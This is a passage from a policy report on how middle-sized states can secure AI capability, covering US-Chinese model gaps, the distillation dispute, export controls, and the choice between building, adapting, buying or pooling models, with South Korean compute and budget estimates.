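| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 140 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
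| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored five points less than GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of the training compute. Some of this efficiency came from its later release, because newer models can use improved methods. The fairest comparison is between Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out within weeks of each other and used almost the same training compute. Qwen3 scored about five points higher, but the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and gpt-oss is a smaller model that costs less to run.

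More computing doesn't guarantee a better model. By these estimates, Grok 4 used almost eight times as much computing as GPT-5 but scored lower. The figures also don't separate good design from distillation, because a developer that trains on the answers of another company's stronger model gets a higher score, but its total doesn't include that company's computing.

Releasing weights openly helped in less direct ways. Outsiders can run the model on their own chips, so the developer doesn't have to serve every user itself, and other Chinese teams can study the model and build on it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) saw the release of Kimi K2 Thinking as a sign that more Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. According to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026), American developers also build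 products on Chinese open models. This shows that the models are useful, but not how much openness improved them. Not every developer released its best model openly, and Alibaba offered its larger Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). American officials had raised the matter privately at talks in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

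The best public account is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained an Alibaba model further on 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers later described using OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach appeals to a company short of chips because it can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

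Distillation is common elsewhere and is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. The serious disagreement is over how much it contributed. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

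The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not that it is the main cause. Most of the projects they describe added skills to a model that a Chinese team had already pretrained, and distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. To measure how much distillation contributes, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, and compare the results. Outsiders could also track the gap as American companies get better at blocking bulk collection. If distillation is the main cause, the gap should widen within one or two generations of models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

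### How large the gap is

Published estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models range from almost nothing to about eight months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model, and identified an earlier American model that it matched. Epoch AI tracks the best Chinese and American models on its index, and Epoch AI (2026) separately compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the top models' performance, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a figure for that comparison. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* covers a comparison of results on leading benchmarks by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence.

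| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on nine benchmarks in five areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models on its index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the same index | 4 months, or 8 points, on average |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
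| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Top Chinese and American models on leading benchmarks | 6%, down from 9% in May |

The gap may feel larger to a user than it looks in percentages. If an American model answers 95% of a test correctly and a Chinese one 92%, the difference is only three points, but the Chinese model makes 60% more mistakes. The Next Web also compares Stanford's 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. A percentage and a range in percentage points may not measure the same thing, so the apparent collapse should be read with some caution.

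A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on how the analyst matches models, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose American developers release a model scoring 140 in January and one scoring 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in December. The lag is eleven months if the Chinese model is matched to the January model and five if it is matched to the July model. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores puts 145 in April, which gives a lag of eight months. CAISI's result is less ambiguous because CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5 from August 2025, according to Digital Today (2026).

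CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four both describe open-weight models in the first half of 2026, so much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. CAISI also belongs to the department that runs the export controls, which is a good reason to want a second estimate but not to dismiss its tests. A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary for that spring. The dated estimates don't cover unreleased models or later releases such as Kimi K3.

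### Did the controls hold China back or speed up its self-reliance?

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States. Chinese companies wanted large numbers of American chips and rented more abroad. They would have had little reason to do so if domestic chips had been good enough, which supports the view that the controls held them back. But American developers were already ahead in 2022 and had much more money. The Next Web puts private AI investment, which excludes state funding, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. A difference of that size could produce a lag of several months even without export controls.

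The rival view is that the controls pushed China to replace American technology sooner. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports fit this view, because they keep customers for domestic chipmakers. However, China was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, so the controls don't explain all of its progress. The import restrictions also suggest that many companies would still choose Nvidia if they could. A government might refuse foreign chips because domestic ones are ready, or because it will accept worse ones for a while to build up the industry.

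The gap between models cannot settle the question by itself. A shortage of chips could widen it while better methods narrow it, leaving it roughly constant. More useful evidence would include:

- **Domestic output:** how many usable chips China makes each year, how fast they are, and whether output has grown faster than it was growing before the controls.
- **Training hardware:** what share of leading Chinese models companies pretrain entirely on domestic chips.
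- **Unequal access:** whether companies that received 10,000 H200s pull ahead of similar companies that did not.
- **Free choice:** which chips companies buy if Beijing lifts its import restrictions.

The November 2026 rule on remote access offers another test. If rented American chips were essential, Chinese releases should slow in 2027, unless domestic chips or H200s fill the gap. For now, the evidence is fairly strong that controls made computing scarcer and more expensive, but weaker that they sped up chipmaking, mainly because reliable production figures are missing. Controls could have both effects, with shortages and higher prices coming first and any gain in self-reliance years later.

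### What a middle-sized state could copy

Some of China's methods are available to almost anyone. A middle-sized state can adopt published model designs, and for many uses Chinese open-weight models may make building its own model unnecessary. Such a state can also obtain enough computing power for the final training run of a model like Kimi K2 Thinking. Several Chinese companies each obtained 10,000 H200s, which would need less than two weeks for that run, and South Korea has 13,000 state-funded GPUs. But South Korea's national purchase is only about the size of one Chinese company's recent supply.

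Distillation would be a poor basis for self-reliance because it needs access to someone else's stronger model, which a cut-off would remove. A team could keep using the answers it had already collected, but those would become outdated as frontier models improved. An American ally would also risk a dispute with the companies and government it depends on.

China's bargaining position is much harder to copy. Its market gave Nvidia a reason to lobby for months to reopen H200 sales, and Trump announced the reopening after meeting Xi. Few countries could refuse hundreds of thousands of chips to protect a domestic industry, because few have one that could meet even part of the demand. China also has several companies that can train strong models, so it can survive the failure of one, while a smaller programme may depend on one or two teams.

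China also had time to adapt, because the United States tightened its controls over four years and left openings to stockpile chips, buy weaker ones and rent computing power overseas. A middle-sized state that lost access to all new chips at once would have only the machines it already owned. Its programme would depend on how many of them it could spare from running existing services to train the next model.

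## Choosing between building, adapting, buying and pooling

A government that fears being cut off from foreign AI can build its own model, adapt an open-weight one, buy foreign access with some kind of guarantee, or pool money and machines with allies. Most governments do several of these at once. South Korea is building its own models, but it also plans AI for All, a free AI service for its whole population, and the companies running it need to use domestic models for only half of the service. The rule appears in *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* (이성엽, 2026), a column in which Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeop tries to distinguish between his government's overlapping AI projects.

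The right mix depends partly on how far the best models are ahead of those anyone can download. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), calls this gap the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, a state can download most of what it needs. If it is large and growing, Washington has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems. A domestic model would then be worth the most, but it would also be hardest to build, because the gap would come from computing power the state doesn't have. The argument for building is therefore strongest somewhere in between. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on average in 2026, which is nearer the small end.

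### What a country wants a model for

One reason for a state to have its own AI is continuity of supply. Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, reports that George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, wants Britain to have its own AI so that it doesn't depend on foreign systems that could be cut off. A weaker model would usually be good enough. For example, the labour ministry's benefits assistant has to be available every day and get the rules right, and a model a year behind the frontier can do both.

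Armed forces may need a model that works without a reliable connection, which rules out hosted access, however good it is. A soldier at the front also needs a model small enough to run on the hardware at hand, so control again matters more than frontier capability. In December 2026 the British government gave the defence company Arondite a £3.1 million contract for software that lets the forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026).

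Defending networks is different, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. A weaker model can partly compensate by making more attempts. If it finds a particular flaw in 10% of attempts, it has an 88% chance of finding that flaw at least once in twenty independent attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). But extra attempts don't help if the flaw is beyond the model's ability, and an attacker with a better model may then be the only one who knows about it. Cyber defence is the best reason to want frontier capability, though a country still gains from a weaker model.

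A domestic model must also be exceptional to give a state bargaining power, because threatening to withhold it has no force if other countries can download a better one for free. Winter-Levy recommends seeking leverage at supply-chain chokepoints, meaning inputs that others need and cannot easily replace, and considers this valuable in almost every future. South Korea already has such leverage through its memory-chip makers. A Korean model would add to it only if it were at the frontier, or much better than its rivals at something foreigners want.

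A model can handle local languages and knowledge without being at the frontier. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than a thousand languages, and about 40% of that text is not in English. The languages include Romansh and Swiss German, which a commercial developer has little reason to prioritise. A government could also get much of this benefit by training an existing model further on local text.

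Developing engineers' skills is a better argument for pretraining. Engineers learn to keep thousands of chips working together by doing it, and adapting someone else's finished model teaches them much less. The model they practise on can be well behind the frontier, but the training run has to be large enough to produce the failures that occur at scale.

The last reason is to keep profits at home. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model competes directly with American companies, so it needs a model close to theirs in quality. A firm that sells software for hospitals or shipyards can build on any adequate model, including a free one. A government can also pay for domestic AI and still see the profits go abroad if the companies it funds are foreign-owned. More than a third of the companies backed by the British government's flagship AI fund are American-owned, according to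 freedom-of-information disclosures in *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026).

### Building from scratch

Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, made the case for building in July 2026, three months after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. He said the United States had moved from promoting open models towards closed ones and that China might do the same (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). He expected governments to tighten their control of frontier models, saying, "They're almost like nuclear weapons". If both countries close their models, a state that relies on downloading them will get no new ones.

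Bae also distinguished between developing domestic foundation models for public services and industry, which the Foundation Model Project already supports, and matching the world's best models. Domestic developers were each receiving the equivalent of roughly 500 to 735 GPUs, while Bae estimated that a Mythos-class model would require about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. In July the government had not yet decided whether to spend on that scale, though it has since planned the separate Frontier AI Project for 2027.

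British supporters make a similar case. In an open letter, technology executives warned that the country risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting argued that businesses can host open-weight models at home and design their systems to switch suppliers, but if foreign companies control the most capable models, "You may have operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty."

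The best objection to building a domestic model is that it may be worse than a free one. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, calls attempts to build everything from chips to frontier models "too slow, too expensive and, for most countries, unachievable". It adds that they could cut a country off from the most advanced AI, the outcome they are meant to prevent. A ministry forced to use an inferior domestic model would suffer a small part of the harm of a cut-off every day, even if no cut-off ever came.

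Bae's argument suggests a reply, and arithmetic shows how strong it is. Suppose the best open-weight models are four months behind the frontier when their developers stop publishing. A country relying on a stored copy would be sixteen months behind a year later. A domestic team that stays twelve months behind the frontier would overtake the stored model after eight months, and one that stays eighteen months behind would overtake it after fourteen.

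| Months since open releases stopped | Lag of the stored foreign model | Lag of a team 12 months behind | Lag of a team 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 8 | 12 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 14 | 18 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 24 | 28 months | 12 months | 18 months |

So a domestic model that is inferior today can still be good insurance against a long interruption. The calculation is optimistic about building, however, because it assumes that the team keeps its pace after open releases stop. Many teams learn from published models and methods, and those that rely on them heavily would slow down just when the country needed their work. A government should ask applicants which parts of their work they could continue without new foreign releases.

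South Korea is also trying to address the risk that nobody may choose the domestic model. An AI for All company with its own model must use domestic models for at least half of the service and other Korean companies' models for at least 30% of it. The government planned to choose two or three of six consortia and support them with 512 B200 GPUs. The scheme gives model developers customers and feedback, but it could also hide a lack of real demand. Lee Seong-yeop warns that a large free service might compete with private Korean ones.

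India is building models below the frontier. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 104 billion rupees (then some $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest item was computing power, which companies and researchers can rent at subsidised prices. Other money went to start-ups, data and training. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, as the first company to build a national language model, and offered it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. It later chose several other companies.

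Swiss public institutions developed Apertus without holding a contest. They trained it on Alps, a national research supercomputer built with Nvidia chips, and published the weights, the training recipe and the means to reconstruct the data. Another country could therefore continue the work if the Swiss stopped, which is rarely possible when a developer publishes only the weights. This looks like good value for skills and languages, but Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2025, is no substitute for Mythos in cyber defence.

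### Adapting an open-weight model

Adaptation ranges from very cheap to fairly expensive. The labour ministry can leave the weights unchanged and include its benefit rules with each question. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on examples of good answers. Or it can continue pretraining on billions of words of local text, which changes the model more but is more expensive and can damage its existing skills.

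Fine-tuning can be cheap because it needn't change every parameter. A large model stores its parameters in matrices, or grids of numbers, and one matrix might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which is about 67 million numbers. In low-rank adaptation, a common technique, the developer freezes this matrix, *W*, and trains two thin ones, *A* with 8,192 rows and 16 columns and *B* with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The model then uses *W* + *AB* in place of *W*. The two thin matrices contain 262,144 numbers, 0.4% of the original. This is usually enough to teach a model a format, a vocabulary or a specialised procedure, but it won't turn a weak model into a frontier one.

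South Korea's planned security model for the public sector takes this approach. Bae said the government could take "the AI models we already have" and fine-tune them with security data and vulnerability scenarios, which are worked examples of how systems fail. The fine-tuned model should identify a wide range of software flaws. The government planned to use it before the end of 2026, and to assess in late 2026 or early 2027 whether private companies could use it too.

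The plan seems sensible because it doesn't depend on Korea first building a model as capable as Mythos. Public agencies' software has many ordinary flaws, and a model that finds most of them reduces the damage a stronger attacker can do. To evaluate the model, officials should run it on old versions of government software with known flaws, and compare its results with those of a foreign frontier model and of the same model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning barely helps, the base model is the limit, and more security data won't remove that limit.

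Lee Seong-yeop asks where the general model should end and the security model begin. Sharing a base saves money, since each improvement to the domestic foundation model also improves the security version. But a model trained to find weaknesses in government systems would help attackers if it leaked, so the specialised weights may have to stay closed even if the base is open. South Korea's plan therefore combines building a foundation model with adapting it for security, and the security model will be only as independent as the foundation model it is based on.

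Japan also supports both building models from scratch and adapting existing ones. Its economy ministry and NEDO, a public funding agency, started the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) in February 2024. GENIAC pays much of the computing bill for selected developers, brings them together to share what they learn and connects them with companies that have data. NEDO selects projects through competitive calls and supported 24 in the third round, in July 2025. In the first round, the company ABEJA took an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral and trained it further on Japanese text. South Korea's contest calls for models built from scratch, whereas GENIAC has accepted a foreign base model where it suited the project.

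The British start-up Doubleword has a £2 million contract to give the UK government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure over 18 months, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. This contract and one with Arondite are the first two awards from a £180 million scheme, run by the Sovereign AI programme, that makes the government an early customer for British AI companies. The companies develop technology for problems set by public bodies and keep the intellectual property. For a problem about the risks of AI agents, Sovereign AI gives preference to solutions suited to wide use, such as those built on open-source frameworks, according to its competition page.

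Some supporters of openness value it for more than saving money. In the foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report on open source, Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, wrote, "Openness isn’t optional. It’s survival. It’s leadership." The institute argues that a country without its own frontier model can still compete over the long term. A team that starts with a strong free model can spend its time adapting it to the country's law, language and users, work that no foreign developer will do for it.

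A country that adapts an open model still depends on the model's developer. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* sets out several ways for these countries to gain more control, and Chatham House warns that relying on open models such as DeepSeek's or Meta's Llama may be a problem for them too. The developer decides whether to release another version and on what terms. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, its terms withheld the rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union. A European ministry could still use older versions it had lawfully obtained, but couldn't assume it would have the same rights to the next one.

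Careful buyers can reduce this risk by preferring models under standard permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which the developer can't withdraw from someone who complies with them, and by keeping the licence text with the weights. They can also fine-tune two base models from different countries, since the examples and tests belong to the ministry and will work with either. This doubles some costs, but if a developer in California or Hangzhou changes its licence, the ministry can switch to the other model within a few weeks and keep its service. Having two models doesn't help if every leading developer stops publishing weights.

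### Buying access with guarantees

Buying is the easiest way to get frontier capability today. A country that spends five years catching up will use worse tools in its hospitals and laboratories during that time. Tony Blair Institute researchers point out that countries can compete by using AI at scale instead of training the most advanced models. Britain's Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, also wants a national plan to include trusted access to leading models, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*.

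Chatham House proposes that a country offer a frontier company specialised capabilities the company needs, in exchange for "guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute infrastructure". South Korea could offer memory chips, and another country might offer scientific data. To make such a deal, a country would need to identify its strengths, concentrate on one or two areas and be able to block foreign takeovers of key companies.

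A British arrangement shows both the appeal and the limits of buying. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models for detecting biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The laboratory gets some of the best models in the world without training any itself. But the credits are prepaid use, so they have no value when the provider isn't allowed to supply the service.

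In June 2026, less than two weeks before the American order to Anthropic, the company announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy uses the episode to show how much access depends on the American government. A contract binds the supplier, but the supplier must obey its own government first, and its contracts usually excuse it for doing so.

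Even a full refund would cover little of the loss. If two million workers each use a service costing $20 a month, the country pays $480 million a year, or about $1.3 million a day. That is about 7% of the $20 million a day that losing the service cost in the earlier illustration, before counting substitutes. A useful guarantee would keep the service running. The ministry could ask the supplier to install the model on the ministry's own machines, allow continued use of the current version if updates stop, and give minimum notice of price rises. An order from Washington could still end updates and support, and a frontier company may well refuse to let its most valuable weights leave its control.

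The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, objects instead to partnerships that give access to technology without building domestic ability, and wants to restructure them around knowledge transfer and joint development. This is a fair criticism, because a country can buy AI for ten years without learning anything about how to make it. Supporters of buying can answer that expertise in using AI is also valuable, and that more people will need it than will need to know how to make AI. A government that accepts that answer should still fund a small technical team, if only to check whether it is getting what it paid for.

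The reply to the political objection is that a country can have leverage of its own. If an American cut-off would also disrupt American companies' supplies, officials in Washington have a reason to hesitate that no contract can give them. But leverage protects a country better against a deliberate threat than against an order like June's, which arose from a dispute with an American company.

### Pooling resources with allies

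Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* states, "No single middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone." The researchers want Britain to build future advanced models jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. They propose following the examples of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but argues that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together.

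Pooling makes more economic sense for AI models than for aircraft, because model weights can be copied at almost no cost. Six countries that split the cost of training a model equally can each have a complete copy for a sixth of the total, whereas partners in an aircraft factory also have to divide its jobs and profits. The members can't copy the supercomputer, however. If it is in one member's territory, the other five can keep using the current model but depend on that member for the next one.

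The European Union already pools resources on a large scale. In February 2026 the European Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which invited European organisations to propose a language model with more than 400 billion parameters (Petryszyn, 2026, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT*). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn that includes the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* reports that the model is to be open-source and work in all 24 official EU languages.

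The size requirement is an odd test of a frontier model, because parameter count is easy to check but a weak measure of quality. A badly trained model with 400 billion parameters may perform worse than a well-trained one with 100 billion. The language requirement is more useful, because commercial developers may neglect the EU's smaller languages and officials can test a model's ability in them directly.

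The supercomputers are further along than the model. EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, has one of the ten most powerful in the world, JUPITER (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). The ranking measures scientific arithmetic, so it doesn't show how quickly JUPITER could train a language model. EuroHPC's next very large system, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. The EU has also ordered LUMI-AI, a €388 million machine in Finland that EuroHPC and six countries will fund. Bull, which the French state owns, will build it with European cooling and interconnect (the links between its processors), but the AI chips will come from the American company AMD (Stanciuc, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, 2026).

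So even a very successful consortium remains exposed to a chip cut-off. It also has its own political risks. If six countries join and each has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, after an election or a budget crisis, the chance that all six are still members after five years is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%. Members may also disagree about who gets the contracts, which languages come first and whether the armed forces may use the result.

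A good founding agreement would assume that a member will leave. It could require members to pay for a whole training run in advance, put a copy of the weights and code in every member country, and let the remaining members keep using a departing member's copy of the data. CERN and Airbus show that countries can cooperate on expensive technology for decades. They had more time than an AI consortium would, since a two-year argument over where to put a computing centre could last longer than a generation of models. Pooling seems more promising where countries already share machines and institutions, as in Europe, than where they would have to create everything first.

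### Britain's plan for chips, and IPPR's alternative

The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June by DSIT, Britain's technology department, is a £1.1 billion plan mainly about chips and computing. It doesn't pay anyone to build a national model, though it is often described as an AI sovereignty plan. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* lists £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030, £120 million for companies developing new chips and £45 million for skills. The British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor, will also put up to £150 million into a fund for hardware companies. The fund's manager, Playground Global, is a Silicon Valley investor, so some of the return from British companies may go to California.

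The British government has set aside £150 million for an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed specification. The commitment covers new inference chips, which run models after training, and requires them to outperform the current state of the art. This lets a start-up show investors that it has a customer, while the government pays only if the chip works. Ministers estimate that 5% of a trillion-dollar market in the early 2030s would bring in $50 billion, but this is not a forecast that Britain will win that share.

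Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says Britain should have enough onshore computing capacity to run critical services, with any surplus going partly to start-ups and universities. It advises against trying to out-build the United States or China, because money is limited, energy is expensive and people dislike data centres. Having the machines in Britain isn't enough to keep critical services running. Amro Awad, an engineer at the University of Oxford, found that foreign cloud companies own most of the computing infrastructure in Britain and operate it through the control plane, the software that controls who can start, stop or use the machines.

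In November the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, published *Locked in*, which criticises the lack of clarity about how much control Britain can achieve. It describes one camp that would accept dependence and negotiate the best terms, and another that would spread Britain's reliance beyond the United States and build technology that others depend on. IPPR leans towards the second but thinks Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone. It recommends that Britain manage dependence on American frontier models jointly with countries that have something substantial to contribute.

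If IPPR is right, the hardware plan won't give Britain much bargaining power without foreign partners. A British-designed inference chip would make existing models cheaper to run, and others might come to need it. But a foreign factory would probably have to make it, and Britain would still need good models to run on it, which the plan doesn't guarantee. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) proposes that Britain help lead cooperation between middle powers. This fits IPPR's advice, but neither proposal would provide a working model during next year's cut-off.

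British companies may supply a model without such a programme. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that the start-up Cosine has signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build Lumen Sovereign, which it plans to train on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI. The government can see what a private team achieves with public machines before deciding whether to pay for more.

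### Which dependences remain

For most middle-sized states, the first purchase should be an adapted open-weight model running on machines the state controls, because it protects essential services soonest. The state can add contracts for the best hosted models, for work that would benefit from them and could survive an interruption. Building or pooling makes sense after that if the country has a goal the cheaper options don't meet, such as training engineers or preparing for a time when nobody publishes weights. South Korea has stronger reasons than most, since it has several capable developers and its own chip industry. The main reasons for a Korean frontier model are cyber defence and bargaining power. The country could meet most of its other aims with the models it is already paying for.

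The table assumes the state stores its model's weights at home and runs the model on foreign-designed chips it already owns, except where it buys hosted access.

| Option | New foreign chips stop | Hosted access ends | Licence terms change | Dependence removed | Dependence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build from scratch | Service continues; the next model is delayed | No effect | Little effect if the state has secured rights to the weights, code and data | Foreign model developers | Foreign chips and the software they need |
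| Adapt an open-weight model | Service continues but cannot grow | No effect | The stored version usually remains lawful under a permissive licence; the next may not | A provider that can switch off today's service | Foreign developers for new versions; foreign chips |
| Buy hosted access with guarantees | Little effect at first | Service stops, whatever the contract promises | Terms hold until renewal, then may worsen | Sudden price rises and some commercial disputes during the contract | The provider, its government and its chips |
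| Pool with allies | Members' services continue; the next joint model is delayed | No effect on members with their own copy | Depends on the founding agreement | Developers outside the group | Foreign chips, the partners and whoever hosts the joint machines |

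## Estimating the compute and money needed

How close a domestic model can come to the frontier depends first on how much computation its budget buys. South Korea has published enough figures to estimate this for both the Foundation Model Project and the Frontier AI Project. Its teams have more computing power for a single training run than American budgets might suggest, but they are much shorter of it for the rest of their work.

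### From chips to training operations

In August 2026 the government decided to give each of the three remaining teams in the Foundation Model Project about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, up from 768, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) quotes an official's figure of about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team to rent them for six months, or 120 billion won for all three.

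The computing available for training is:

Total operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and 40% is a common assumption, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia rates the B200 at 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 16-bit numbers. Some specification sheets show twice that, but they count a shortcut for skipping zeros that pretraining rarely uses. Six months is about 1.58 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so each team gets:

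1,000 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

At 30% utilisation the total falls to 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and spending a month setting up the machines removes a sixth of it. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed and brings the total to 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses to process that token. Motif 3, from a company that was in the contest until August, has 314 billion parameters but uses only 13.2 billion for each token. Training such a model on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 13.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a ninth of one team's six-month total, so the support provides ample compute for one efficient model of this size.

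### What 4.7 trillion won would buy

The proposed 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) budget for South Korea's Frontier AI Project consists of 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The GPU figure is rounded from 3.85 trillion (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*). Companies must also contribute, and a lawmaker put their share at 11 trillion won in a hearing (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*). President Lee Jae Myung presented the 4.7 trillion in November, in addition to 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*).

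The chip budget works out at 385 million won ($285,000) per Vera Rubin GPU. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the sum presumably also covers servers, networking, installation and perhaps years of operation. The government paid about 112 million won per GPU for its first 13,000, and its 2026 purchase of 10,000 recent GPUs for 2 trillion won comes to 200 million each. Each Vera Rubin GPU is budgeted at 3.4 times the price of one from the first purchase. It is about 3.9 times as fast as a B200 for 8-bit calculations and 1.8 times as fast for 16-bit ones.

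On these figures, South Korea is getting little more speed per won than before, or even less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. This doesn't prove that the government is overpaying, because the purchases may not cover the same things, but it is a good reason for the government to publish what the price includes.

The data budget is meant to pay for about a trillion high-quality tokens, at 0.8 won each. A large training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would use nearly 60 trillion tokens under a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The purchased text would be less than 2% of that, so it would probably be most useful late in training, when developers concentrate on their best material.

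The number format changes the computing estimate much more than any other assumption. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) gives a speed of 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, which matches Nvidia's rating for training with 4-bit numbers. The speed is half that for 8-bit numbers and about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> for 16-bit ones. The table assumes 40% utilisation for six months. Its last column compares each total with the 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations estimated for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database according to Our World in Data.

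| Chips | Number format | Speed per chip (operations a second) | Six-month total | Share of GPT-6 Astra's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.5% |
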